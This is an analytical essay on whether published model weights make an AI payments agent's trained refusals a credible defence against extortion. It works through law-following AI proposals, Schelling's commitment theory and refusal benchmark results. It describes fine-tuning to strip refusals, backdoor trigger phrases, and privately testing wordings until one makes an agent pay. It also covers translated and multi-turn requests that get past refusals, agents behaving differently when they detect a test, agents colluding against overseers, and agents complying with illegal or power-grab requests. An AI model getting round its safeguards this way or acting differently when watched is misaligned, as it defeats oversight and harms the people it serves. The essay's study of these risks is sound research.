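# Open model weights as evidence of an AI agent's refusals and as a means of removing them

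## Law-following agents, open weights and coercion

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, such as sending and reading messages, filing documents and moving money. As companies and governments give agents more authority, some legal scholars have proposed that they should refuse instructions to break the law. Such refusals might also protect against threats, since there is little point in threatening an agent that will not give in. Whether they do depends on what the person making the threat believes about the agent, which depends in part on who can get a copy of its model.

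Suppose a hospital uses an agent that checks suppliers' invoices against deliveries and releases the money itself. An extortionist who has copied the hospital's patient records writes to the agent, threatening to put them online that night unless it pays two million dollars to a company against an invoice for scanners that nobody delivered. The payment would be fraud, which the developer has trained the agent to refuse. An extortionist who is sure the agent will refuse has little reason to write at all, but one who thinks it might give way loses almost nothing by trying.

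If the developer has published the model, the extortionist can download it, try his threat on his own copy in a thousand different wordings, and count how often it pays. If it never does, he has a better reason to leave the hospital's agent alone than any assurance from the developer could give him. But the hospital's technicians can also download the model and alter their copy until it pays. An extortionist who understands this may threaten the technicians instead of the agent.

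### Loyal within the law

Four legal scholars make the fullest case for agents that refuse illegal orders in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). They have in mind agents more capable than the hospital's, able to do anything at a computer that a human expert can do. They argue that such an agent should be loyal to its principal, the person or body it acts for, but only within the law. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea a little more fully, as an AI that refuses both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The second requirement matters in the hospital because a frightened manager who tells the agent only to "make this go away" has given no illegal order, yet the agent still may not pay the false invoice.

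The proposal centers on obedience to criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs). It does not require perfect obedience to every statute, and its proponents accept that an agent might sometimes take a legal risk.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever that serves its principal. They compare the henchman to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would hurt him far more than saving a few minutes would help. A henchman considers the law only for the consequences of breaking it. They expect a market for henchmen, because a henchman will not trade its employer's secrets for a lighter sentence and its memory may be erasable. For the principal, every built-in legal constraint also makes it harder to get things done.

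The difference between a henchman and a law-following agent matters when someone makes a threat, because a threat is meant to change what serves the victim best. Before the extortionist writes, even a henchman would decline to pay a false invoice, since paying would cost the hospital two million dollars and bring it nothing. After he writes, paying may cost the hospital less than the leak would, so a henchman that expects nobody to notice the fraud pays. A law-following agent should still refuse, because the threat doesn't make the payment legal.

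That step goes beyond what O'Keefe and colleagues argue. They do not consider whether a refusal deters people from making threats, or discuss publishing models. Their article does include extortion, but the agent is the extortionist. In an invented case, an agent working for criminals blackmails a sixteen-year-old who has boasted online of his cryptocurrency gains. The closest the article comes to the question is a footnote suggesting that law-following agents could make contracts and treaties cheaper to enforce. Agents could do that only if the other side had good reason to expect them to keep to the terms, which economists call a credible commitment. Protection from coercion also requires a credible commitment, because the extortionist must have good reason to expect the agent to refuse.

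O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about agents that exercise government power, partly because the usual penalties are less effective against them. They imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" who can be sued under the statute, the state is immune, and the medical staff acted in good faith on a forged note.

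The other part of the reason is political. A leader who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. A workforce of AI henchmen removes that obstacle. In a second invented case, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and they hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that a government should have to show that an agent follows the law before putting it to work in such a role, and they suggest that Congress make this a condition of funding. They also warn that an agent might contain a backdoor, a secret phrase that switches off its constraints, which is a problem for any claim that an agent will refuse. They take no firm position on agents in private hands, because lawsuits and the police may be enough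 of a check there. A private hospital's payments agent is therefore at the edge of their concern, though it shows more clearly how coercion works.

O'Keefe and colleagues report that few of the more than forty scholars at the 2025 Cambridge workshop disputed that liability is a weak check on government agents. The participants argued much more about whether automatic compliance would enforce rules more strictly than legislators intended, and whether talk of an agent's duties draws attention away from its developer. The Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe and Winter are directors, hosted the workshop, so the agreement about liability is probably slightly weaker evidence than it would be from a neutral gathering.

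### Weights, refusal training and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text, does arithmetic on it using billions of stored numbers called weights, and produces new text one piece at a time. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting each one slightly, over and over, to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. An agent is a language model plus ordinary software that turns its text into actions, such as a call to the hospital's bank. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

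The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers use the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can then download the model, run it and build on it, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains. Developers can have a commercial motive for publishing. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and within three days had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model on their own machines, as Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, and would also let them modify it.

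Refusals also come from training. A model that has only learned to continue text from books and websites has no settled habit of declining requests, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the weights to favour the kind they prefer. In another, which the developer Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, a model judges the answers against written principles, including one that discourages help with illegal activity. This training produces a refusal disposition, a tendency to decline certain requests that may be strong in one situation and weak in another. The weights contain no line of code that forbids false invoices. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, illustrate how uneven this tendency can be: on different tests, it refused 85 to 99 per cent of the requests it should have refused and answered 71 to 85 per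 cent of those it should have answered.

A model that habitually refuses requests does not necessarily follow the law. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people get round rules, even when the rules are absurd or come from an illegitimate authority. Agents at work can also break rules they should follow. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) reports tests of agents in simulated workplaces for compliance with the European Union's AI Act and data protection law. The best model scored 70 per cent, and no open-weight model scored above 39. All the models tested also did things that their own makers' usage policies forbid, at rates from 2 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.3. A model may well refuse to take part in an obvious fraud more reliably than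 it follows the details of data protection law, so these results don't show how the hospital's agent would respond to the extortionist, but they give him a reason to test it before assuming anything.

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. The hospital might fine-tune a published model on a few thousand old invoices so that it learns the local supplier codes. Someone else can use the same technique to remove refusals, by pairing requests the model used to refuse with compliant answers and training on them until the refusals fade. This has turned out to be cheap. Closed models can also be altered this way, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service in which the customer submits examples and uses the altered model without holding its weights. But the developer runs that training and can reject examples or withdraw the altered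 model, which is control that nobody has over a downloaded copy.

The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading closed ones. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months where the test data were public and eight to ten months where they were private.

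Open models' lag of a few months behind closed ones hardly matters for paying invoices. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive back-office work, and a payments agent does this kind of work. A hospital whose agent runs on a closed model can alter that model only as far as the developer allows. But it can replace the model with an altered open one, and because the lag is small, the replacement would probably do the job.

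### What a coercer has to believe

An extortionist gives up on the agent only if he believes that it will refuse as it runs now, and that nobody will change or replace it so that it complies before his deadline passes. Published weights are evidence of whether the current agent will refuse, but they also give anyone who controls the running agent a means of removing its refusals.

A little arithmetic shows how the two combine. Let *r* be the probability, in the coercer's own estimate, that the agent refuses as it stands. Let *c* be the probability that, once it has refused, somebody alters or replaces it and the illegal act goes ahead. His chance of getting what he wants is then

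(1 − *r*) + *r* × *c*.

The first term covers an agent that gives way by itself, and the second an agent that refuses until someone changes it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the extortionist puts *r* at 0.90 with a closed model, and that publication lets him run enough tests to raise it to 0.99. If he has no way to get the agent changed, *c* is zero and his chance of success drops from 10 per cent to 1. Suppose instead that he can frighten the people who run the agent, and that publication raises *c* from 0.05 to 0.30 because they now have an easy way to give in. His chance then rises from about 15 per cent to about 31, even though he is surer than before that the agent itself will refuse. The tests could also lower *r*. If the downloaded copy pays up one time in five, *r* falls to 0.80, and publication encourages even an extortionist who has no way to get the agent changed.

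How far *c* can move depends on the coercer's power over the agent's owner. The owner is whoever controls the running copy and can replace or alter its weights. This is often the principal, as when the hospital runs the model on its own servers, but it may be a software supplier that the hospital pays.

The weakest coercer can only send messages to the agent and hope that it gives in without being changed. A stronger one threatens the owner or the owner's staff and demands that they change or replace the agent. Sometimes the owner is the coercer, as when a hospital director wants the false invoice paid and the agent refuses. A government may own the agents it commands, and if it does not, it may have the power to order the owner or the developer to alter them.

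## When a visible refusal deters a threat

People are sometimes safer when they cannot give in to a threat. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) made this observation part of an economic theory of bargaining, and many of its examples come from ordinary life. Some truck owners put up signs telling thieves that the driver had no control over the alarm or the lock. Banks fitted their vaults with time locks, so robbers gained nothing by threatening the manager with a gun. If a police officer wrote a car's number on an unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver, the driver had no reason to threaten him.

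The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which Schelling (1980) also mentions more drastic defences against extortion. A man might have his assets legally impounded, or break the hand he signs cheques with. An agent that will not pay false invoices could protect a hospital in the same way, without injuring anyone. This works only if the agent really is unable to pay them, the extortionist knows this before he commits himself to the threat, and the inability is hard for anyone to undo.

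### Real, known in time and hard to undo

Schelling points out that it is easier to convince people of something true than of something false, so the surest way to seem unable to comply is to actually be unable to. A trained refusal is a real inability in this sense, but it is weaker than a time lock because people can argue with it. Schelling uses the term casuistry for persuading the other side that its commitment does not cover the case at hand. The extortionist could try this on the hospital's agent by forging a delivery note for the scanners. The agent might then pay because it believed the scanners had arrived, even though it would still refuse to commit fraud.

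A threat is a commitment too, so the extortionist needs to learn of the agent's refusal before he makes the threat. Once he has announced publicly that he will post the patient records unless the hospital pays, he loses credibility if he backs down. Learning then that the agent never pays helps neither side. At that stage, Schelling writes, it "does no good to be incredulous, or out of town". Published weights let an extortionist test the model weeks before he writes to anyone, provided he knows which model the hospital uses.

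Some defences against threats work by hiding the target's choice instead. A voter in a secret ballot cannot prove how he voted, so nobody can usefully threaten him over it. The hospital can't use that defence, because the extortionist will see whether the money arrives.

Schelling uses a house sale to show why a commitment must be hard to undo. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the seller the contract. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. The bet has only moved the bargaining to the third person, who may or may not be harder to reach.

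Technicians who can retrain the hospital's agent are in the third person's position.

### Two conditions

Take first an extortionist who can only write to the agent. Let *q* be the chance that the agent complies, *B* his gain if it does, and *c* the cost to him of making the threat. (From here on *c* is a sum of money, and no longer the chance that somebody alters the agent.) The threat pays if

*qB* > *c*.

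Suppose he expects to keep one million of the two million dollars after paying the launderers, and the threat costs him 20,000 dollars, counting his time, the risk of prison and the lower price the records will fetch once the hospital has called the police. The threat then pays if *q* is above 20,000 / 1,000,000, or 2 per cent. To deter him, the agent must give in less than one time in fifty, and he must believe that it does.

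That is a demanding standard for a trained refusal. If threats were like the requests in OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.5 would have met the standard on some of those tests and missed it by a wide margin on others. The standard is stricter when threats cost less to make. If software writes the messages and the extortionist runs little risk of arrest, *c* might be 200 dollars, and *q* would have to be below one in 5,000.

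The chance *q* also has to cover all his attempts. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of success and he sends a hundred, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. To keep the total under 2 per cent, the agent could give in to only about one message in 5,000. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that has refused one wording will probably refuse similar ones, and somebody at the hospital may notice the repeated attempts. Even so, the refusal rate from a single test is a poor guide to *q*.

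An owner under threat makes a different comparison. Let *H* be the harm the owner expects if he refuses, less whatever he would have to hand over. Let *k* be the price of removing the agent's refusal, and *L* the expected legal cost of the crime, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. The owner gives in if

*H* > *k* + *L*.

An extortionist who can reach the owner no longer cares much about *q*. He multiplies *B* by the chance that the owner's condition holds and compares the result with *c*.

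The quantity *k* measures how hard it is to get round the refusal by the easiest route, which need not involve the weights. The hospital might fine-tune its agent, switch to another one, or have a clerk pay the invoice by hand. If a clerk can do that in five minutes, *k* is close to zero whether or not the developer has published anything. Similarly, a time lock protects the bank manager only because there is no other way into the vault.

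Where the agent controls the only route to the money, publishing the weights can greatly lower *k*, because the owner no longer needs the developer's help to change the model. If *H* is smaller than *L*, the owner refuses even when *k* is zero, and if *H* is larger than *L* plus the value of *k* for a closed model, he gives in with or without publication. Publication therefore changes the outcome only for owners in between, for whom the act is worth its legal risk but not the added trouble of defeating a closed model.

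Both terms on the right of the condition can be changed deliberately. An old English law raised *L* by making it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Schelling notes that the law, though seemingly cruel to the victims, gave pirates less reason to demand tribute. He also imagines firms that could change *k* by holding other people's commitments and that depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. A software supplier that ran payment agents for hundreds of hospitals, and never altered one at a customer's request, would be such a firm. Frightening one hospital's director would not be enough to get its agent changed, although the extortionist could still try the supplier.

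### Better information for the coercer

Publishing the weights lets an extortionist estimate *q* himself, so it reveals weak refusals as well as strong ones. Whether publication leads to more or fewer threats depends on what he believed about *q* before he could test the model.

Suppose a quarter of hospitals have weak agents, which give in to 20 per cent of threats, and the rest have strong agents, which never give in. If all the models are closed and the attacker cannot tell which agents are weak, *q* is 5 per cent for every hospital. A threat then brings in 50,000 dollars on average and costs 20,000, so he threatens them all. If the models are open and testing them is cheap, he threatens only the hospitals with weak agents. Publishing the weights spares the hospitals with strong agents and leaves the others no worse off, since he was already threatening them.

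If instead only one hospital in twenty has a weak agent, *q* is 1 per cent with closed models. A threat then brings in 10,000 dollars on average, so he threatens nobody. With open models he finds the weak agents and threatens their owners, for an average return of 200,000 dollars. The owners of strong agents gain nothing, because nobody was threatening them before. The good reputation of the strong agents had protected the hospitals with weak ones, and publishing the weights removed that protection.

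Testing may also raise *q*. An extortionist writing to a closed agent has to guess which wording will work, and his failed attempts may alert the hospital. If he has his own copy of the agent, he can test as many messages as he likes in private and send only one that worked.

### Commitments seen imperfectly

Schelling's argument works only if the other side sees the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error in what the other side sees eliminates the advantage of committing first.

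The reasoning is easiest to follow in a game from *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), which tested the result on students. The payoffs come from a market with two competing companies, but the order of preferences fits the hospital case well. In the version below, the hospital chooses a firm or a soft agent, and the extortionist decides whether to threaten. Each cell gives the hospital's payoff, then the extortionist's.

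| | Extortionist stays away | Extortionist threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Firm agent | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Soft agent | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Whatever the extortionist does, the hospital is better off with the soft agent, because it raises fewer objections to ordinary work and can pay if threatened. But the extortionist prefers to threaten a soft agent and avoid a firm one. If he can see which agent the hospital has, the hospital should choose the firm one, because it then gets 4.80 instead of 3.20.

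Suppose his evidence is wrong one time in a hundred, and he is certain the hospital has chosen the firm agent. Even if his test indicates a soft agent, he will blame the test and make no threat. The hospital can therefore switch to the soft agent without being threatened and collect 6.40, so he was wrong to be certain. If each side must settle on one definite choice, the only stable outcome is a soft agent and a threat, which is also the outcome when he has no evidence.

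Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on ruling out random choices. If players can randomise and errors are rare, there is always an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In the hospital's version, where the extortionist's evidence is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the hospital chooses the firm agent 99 per cent of the time. The extortionist stays away whenever his evidence indicates a firm agent, and threatens about half the time when it indicates a soft one. The risk of being caught with a soft agent keeps the hospital from switching.

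The students mostly behaved as van Damme and Hurkens would expect. Huck and Müller had twenty pairs play each version for five rounds, with new opponents each round, and drew numbered chips from an urn to decide when the evidence would be wrong. The number of first movers who chose to commit rose from 13 to 19 out of 20 when the evidence was wrong 1 per cent of the time, and from 7 to 14 when it was wrong 10 per cent of the time.

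Other work is less encouraging. Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment?*, modelled players who learn the game gradually, and found that the advantage of commitment can still disappear under most kinds of learning. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that a small cost of looking removes this advantage just as a small error does. An extortionist who is sure of what he will find does not pay to look, and the hospital can exploit that. Running a large downloaded model costs money, though little compared with a million dollars. Morgan and Várdy also found that commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational, which may be why it kept its value among the students.

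Occasional mistakes in testing a published model are therefore probably tolerable. A secret change to the weights is more serious, because it is not a random error. The errors in the students' evidence came from random draws from an urn, and a first mover who chose the soft option still had a 99 per cent chance of exposure. An owner who alters his private copy leaves the published file unchanged. The extortionist's tests then come out the same whichever agent the hospital runs, so he learns nothing from them about its choice.

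Economists have studied a similar problem with contracts that outsiders cannot see. An employer might gain by hiring a negotiator on terms that reward stubbornness, if the other side could read the terms. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) found that such a contract does not work as a commitment when the other side can't read it. This result assumes everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems between employer and negotiator, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. When those conditions fail, an unseen contract can still work as a commitment.

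Katz's exceptions come from friction between the employer and a human agent. A payments agent doesn't negotiate wages or dislike effort, so his negative answer probably fits it better than it fits a lawyer or a salesman. The remaining friction is *k*, the cost of altering the agent. If altering it is expensive, an extortionist can infer without inspecting it that the hospital has probably left it alone. Publishing the weights can make alteration cheaper, which weakens that inference and makes a secret change more plausible even if the hospital hasn't made one.

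### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make a kind of commitment that Schelling's negotiators could not, because one program can read another's instructions before it acts. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium for games between such programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.

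Now suppose each player submits a program that receives the other's program as input. One of Tennenholtz's programs, known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Such a pair of programs is called a program equilibrium. Here it makes cooperation stable in a game where ordinary players would defect.

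An agent that refuses regardless of the threat is a simpler program than CliqueBot, but it relies on the same mechanism. The extortionist reads the program, sees that a threat would achieve nothing, and doesn't make one.

The mechanism assumes that each player acts through the same program it hands over for inspection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap in a program that behaves as they please and that the other side cannot tell from the original, the stable outcomes with definite choices are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. Published weights meet this assumption only if something ties them to the agent at work, such as a signed statement from the hardware it runs on.

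*Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe's 2022 blog post, describes a similar gap in agreements between AI developers. Two leading firms would like to share profits and adopt common safety measures to avoid racing each other. But one fears that the other's agent will secretly earn money outside the firm and post cheques directly to its shareholders, where a court order could not easily reach the money. Unless the firms can show that their agents will keep to the agreement, they will probably not sign. O'Keefe proposes that both firms use only law-following agents and let a neutral third party, sworn to confidentiality, inspect the agents and their development. The inspector would verify that each agent will follow the law once it is in use. A published file cannot establish this by itself.

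That arrangement suits two firms that both want a deal. The extortionist has no agreement with the hospital and no right to send an inspector, so he would have to trust someone else's account of what an inspector found.

Unlike ordinary programs, weights are also nearly impossible to read, and nobody can yet tell whether a model will refuse by reading its billions of numbers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes weights as incomprehensible to other agents, and its agents write their strategies as source code instead. Language models can read source code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), models read 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always did. The best model at the time predicted 88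 per cent correctly.

An outsider can run the weights to simulate the agent. Simulating an opponent instead of proving things about its code is a separate branch of the theory, and Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer contributed to it in 2023. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if both sides simulate each other, each simulation may contain another without end. Extortion avoids this problem because only the extortionist simulates the other side. But his simulations cover only the wordings he tries, whereas a proof that the agent never pays would cover every wording.

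The one-sidedness also works against the hospital. When two programs can read each other, each can make its cooperation depend on what it finds. A hospital's agent cannot tell whether an extortionist has practised on a copy of it, so it cannot respond differently to one who has. Simulation may then lead extortionists to make threats that would not otherwise have been worth making, as it did above for the one hospital in twenty with a weak agent.

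Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only a clue about their opponent. They measured transparency from 0, where the clue is worthless, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. A program's caution was the minimum probability of facing a suitable partner at which it would cooperate. At a caution of 0.8, both sides defected in every equilibrium when transparency was 0.47. When transparency was 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, clues about behaviour were enough for cooperation from a transparency of 0.14, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

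These results come from eight short programs playing one game, in which cooperation represents AI agents colluding against their overseers, something the researchers want to prevent. The sudden jump may still carry over to threats, because the extortionist's decision also has a threshold. Evidence that lowers his estimate of *q* from 10 per cent to 3 per cent does not deter him, but a further fall to 1 per cent does.

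Duclaux and colleagues warn that testing can restrain a program only if the program cannot tell a test from real use. Otherwise, it can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. The extortionist faces the reverse problem when he tests the agent on his laptop. If the agent recognises the test, it might pay there, where no money moves, and refuse at the hospital.

### Coercers who threaten anyway

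The analysis so far assumes an extortionist who wants this hospital's money and can calculate whether a threat is profitable. A gang that regularly blackmails hospitals may threaten one that will never pay, and carry out the threat, to frighten the next. Schelling explains that this makes threats believable because the person making them can point to the long-run value of a reputation for keeping his word. If that reputation is worth *R* to the gang, the threat is profitable when *qB* + *R* exceeds *c*. If *R* is above 20,000 dollars, even an agent that never gives in does not deter the gang.

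But *R* depends on what the other hospitals do. If they all ran the same firm agent and could not bypass it, a reputation for ruthlessness would earn the gang nothing. As long as some of them let frightened managers approve payments, the gang can profit from making an example of a hospital that refuses. Sharing one model also has a drawback, because a message that defeats the agent in one hospital will probably defeat it in the others. The gang can then spread the effort of finding that message over all of them.

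A gang can also build its reputation within a single case. Schelling suggests breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that carrying out the first few makes the rest believable. The gang might post fifty patients' records on Monday and a hundred on Tuesday. This would have no effect on an agent that never pays, but the hospital's director would become more certain of *H* each day.

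Some coercers do not consider whether a threat will succeed, or they judge it badly. Schelling stresses that irrationality takes many forms, including muddled values, faulty arithmetic, an inability to receive messages, and groups whose members want different things. A gang whose software sends the same demand to ten thousand addresses will not find out which model each hospital runs. The agent's refusal still keeps the gang from getting the money, but publishing the weights does not prevent the threat.

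The hospital suffers when deterrence fails. Schelling concedes that both sides lose if the victim's obstinacy does not convince the extortionist, who then commits himself to the threat. Suppose that a leak would cost the hospital five million dollars and paying would cost it two million. If extortionists always carried out their threats when refused and always kept their word when paid, a firm agent would save the hospital money only if it cut the number of threats by more than 60 per cent. If an extortionist keeps a copy of the records and returns for a second payment, paying becomes more expensive, so a smaller reduction in threats would be enough for the firm agent to save money.

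## What outsiders can learn from published weights

The extortionist will be deterred only if he believes that the hospital's agent pays less than one time in fifty. If the developer has published the model's weights, the extortionist can run his own copy and count how often it pays. With more skill, he can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A regulator, a journalist or the hospital can do the same.

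### Counting refusals

Someone who tests a closed model sends every request to the developer's computers. The developer can record the requests, suspend the account, or replace the model overnight, so that earlier results no longer describe the current model. Downloaded weights stay the same until the tester changes them. The tester can run the model ten thousand times without the developer knowing, and anyone else with the same weights can repeat the tests.

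Testing the file also separates the model from whatever its provider has put around it. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Moonshot's model in two set-ups. In one, the model ran on Moonshot's own service with the company's filter switched on. In the other, a different company hosted the official weights with no filter. A refusal in the first set-up may come from the filter, which a hospital running its own copy would not have. (The model also reasoned before answering in the first set-up and not in the second, so the filter need not explain the whole of any difference.)

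How much a series of refusals proves is a matter of simple probability. Let *q* again be the chance that the agent complies with a threat, and suppose that the runs are independent. The chance of *n* refusals in a row is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, an unbroken series of *n* refusals would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians express this by saying that the rate is below 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

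Three hundred clean runs support a rate below 1 per cent, but 100 support only a rate below 3 per cent, which is not enough to deter the extortionist. He would need to see about 150. The 200-dollar threat, with its limit of one in 5,000, requires 15,000 clean runs. If the agent pays once in 300 runs, the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

Real runs are seldom independent. If a model is set to always choose its most likely next word, 300 repetitions of one message should produce the same answer and so count as a single observation. Varying the wording only partly solves this. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) expanded 60 handwritten requests into 600 and ran each of them ten times. For one model, Qwen3 8B, treating the runs as independent gave a confidence interval 6.4 points wide. Allowing for correlation between results widened it to 16.3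 points, as if there had been less than a sixth as many observations. By the same ratio, 300 clean runs would count as fewer than 50 and would support only an upper limit above 6 per cent.

The limit also applies only to situations like the ones tested. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open-weight models on 572 harmful requests, in English and in machine translations into 13 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 per cent of the requests in English, 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. Google's Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4 per cent in English, or about two requests, and 56.6 per cent in Yoruba. Someone who tested it only in English could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence that its compliance rate was not much above 1 per cent.

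Testers may think to vary the language of a prompt, but other changes are harder to foresee. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to research in which models passed standard tests and then failed in particular situations, sometimes after only a slight change in how the task was presented. She therefore argues that a law-following agent needs new tests whenever its tools or surroundings change, and that one certificate before release is not enough.

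An extortionist makes the problem worse because he doesn't pick his wording at random. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 makes the agent pay every time. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random has a 97 per cent chance of missing it, and will then report a rate below 1 per cent. But *q* is 1 for anyone who has found that wording on a private copy, so the hospital should be less reassured than the tester by a series of random tests in which the agent never paid.

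### What tests of illegal orders have found

The research foundation Aithos released a platform called LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents) in May 2026. It places a model acting as an agent in a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records, and gives it instructions that it can carry out only by breaking a particular provision of the EU's AI Act or data protection law. A second model plays the user and supplies the results of the agent's actions. This second model can read the agent's private reasoning and looks for ways past any resistance. Three more models then compare the transcript with the text of the law and decide whether the agent broke it.

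The first round had more than 3,000 runs, covering twelve models and ten scenarios. Human experts, including lawyers, reviewed the verdicts and agreed with 96.7 per cent of them. The models' average rates of obeying the law ranged from 7 to 54 per cent. In one scenario, the leader of an engineering team asks for an overview of how engaged each employee seems, based on their work messages. The AI Act bans inferring employees' emotions in this way, but every model did so in every run. In another, a financial company has told its assistant never to say which firms it shares customers' data with. Claude Opus 4.7 questioned that instruction in every run but still followed it in 8 per cent of them, four times the rate that would deter the extortionist.

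*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* first tested these agents without telling them to obey European law, then repeated the tests with instructions that named the jurisdiction, quoted the statute and gave worked examples of the breaches to avoid. Average compliance with the law rose from 31 to 44 per cent. The best model's score of 70 per cent and the highest open-weight score of 39 per cent come from this second round.

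A reader objected in the comments that the agents' instructions conflicted, because the same employer told them to obey the law and to do something illegal. Another reader replied that such conflicts are realistic, since a company's legal department might write one part of the instructions and its marketing department another. The objection is a fair criticism of the title, which suggests that the agents broke the law on their own initiative. But the conflict makes the results more relevant to coercion, because an illegal order from a principal always conflicts with the law, and a law-following agent is supposed to put the law first. Aithos itself gives a more important caution, which is that the second model is trying to wear the agent down, so the percentages are useful for comparing models but do not predict how often agents break the law in real offices.

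The definition of law-following AI also covers illegal means of carrying out lawful orders, and Lichkovski and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave the agent harmless requests that it could fulfil lawfully or unlawfully, covering data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct. The researchers compared the agent's first action with a list of unlawful choices, so they didn't need a model to judge it. Seven models acted lawfully in 38.1 to 55.3 per cent of the runs that counted.

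Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash came first, but the small open-weight Qwen3 8B was second with 52.7 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1. The larger Qwen models did worse than the small one. Giving Gemini the text of the relevant law made almost no difference. These figures are less reliable because the researchers discarded every run in which the agent did not use the tool that the task required. In the worst category, they kept only about 30 per cent of runs. The discarded runs would include any in which the agent declined to act because it noticed a legal problem.

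Both sets of tests concern rules that many office workers would break without noticing. Models do much better when a request is obviously evil. Hernandez Delgado describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 requests for help with war crimes, such as targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of them, and the best refused over 98 per cent.

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios involving requests that would help a government or a company gain undue power. The requests took six forms, ranging from a blunt request to a routine programming job. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request. Grok 4 complied with half of them, and DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, complied with nearly 80 per cent. When Hall spread the request over several messages, DeepSeek complied every time.

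In the programming form, the model received software whose purpose was clear from the code, and a request for a small improvement. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in the database of a social credit system. Claude Opus 4.6 added record-keeping to software that gave worse answers to a company's critics, but it refused to improve a program for finding and disrupting political dissidents.

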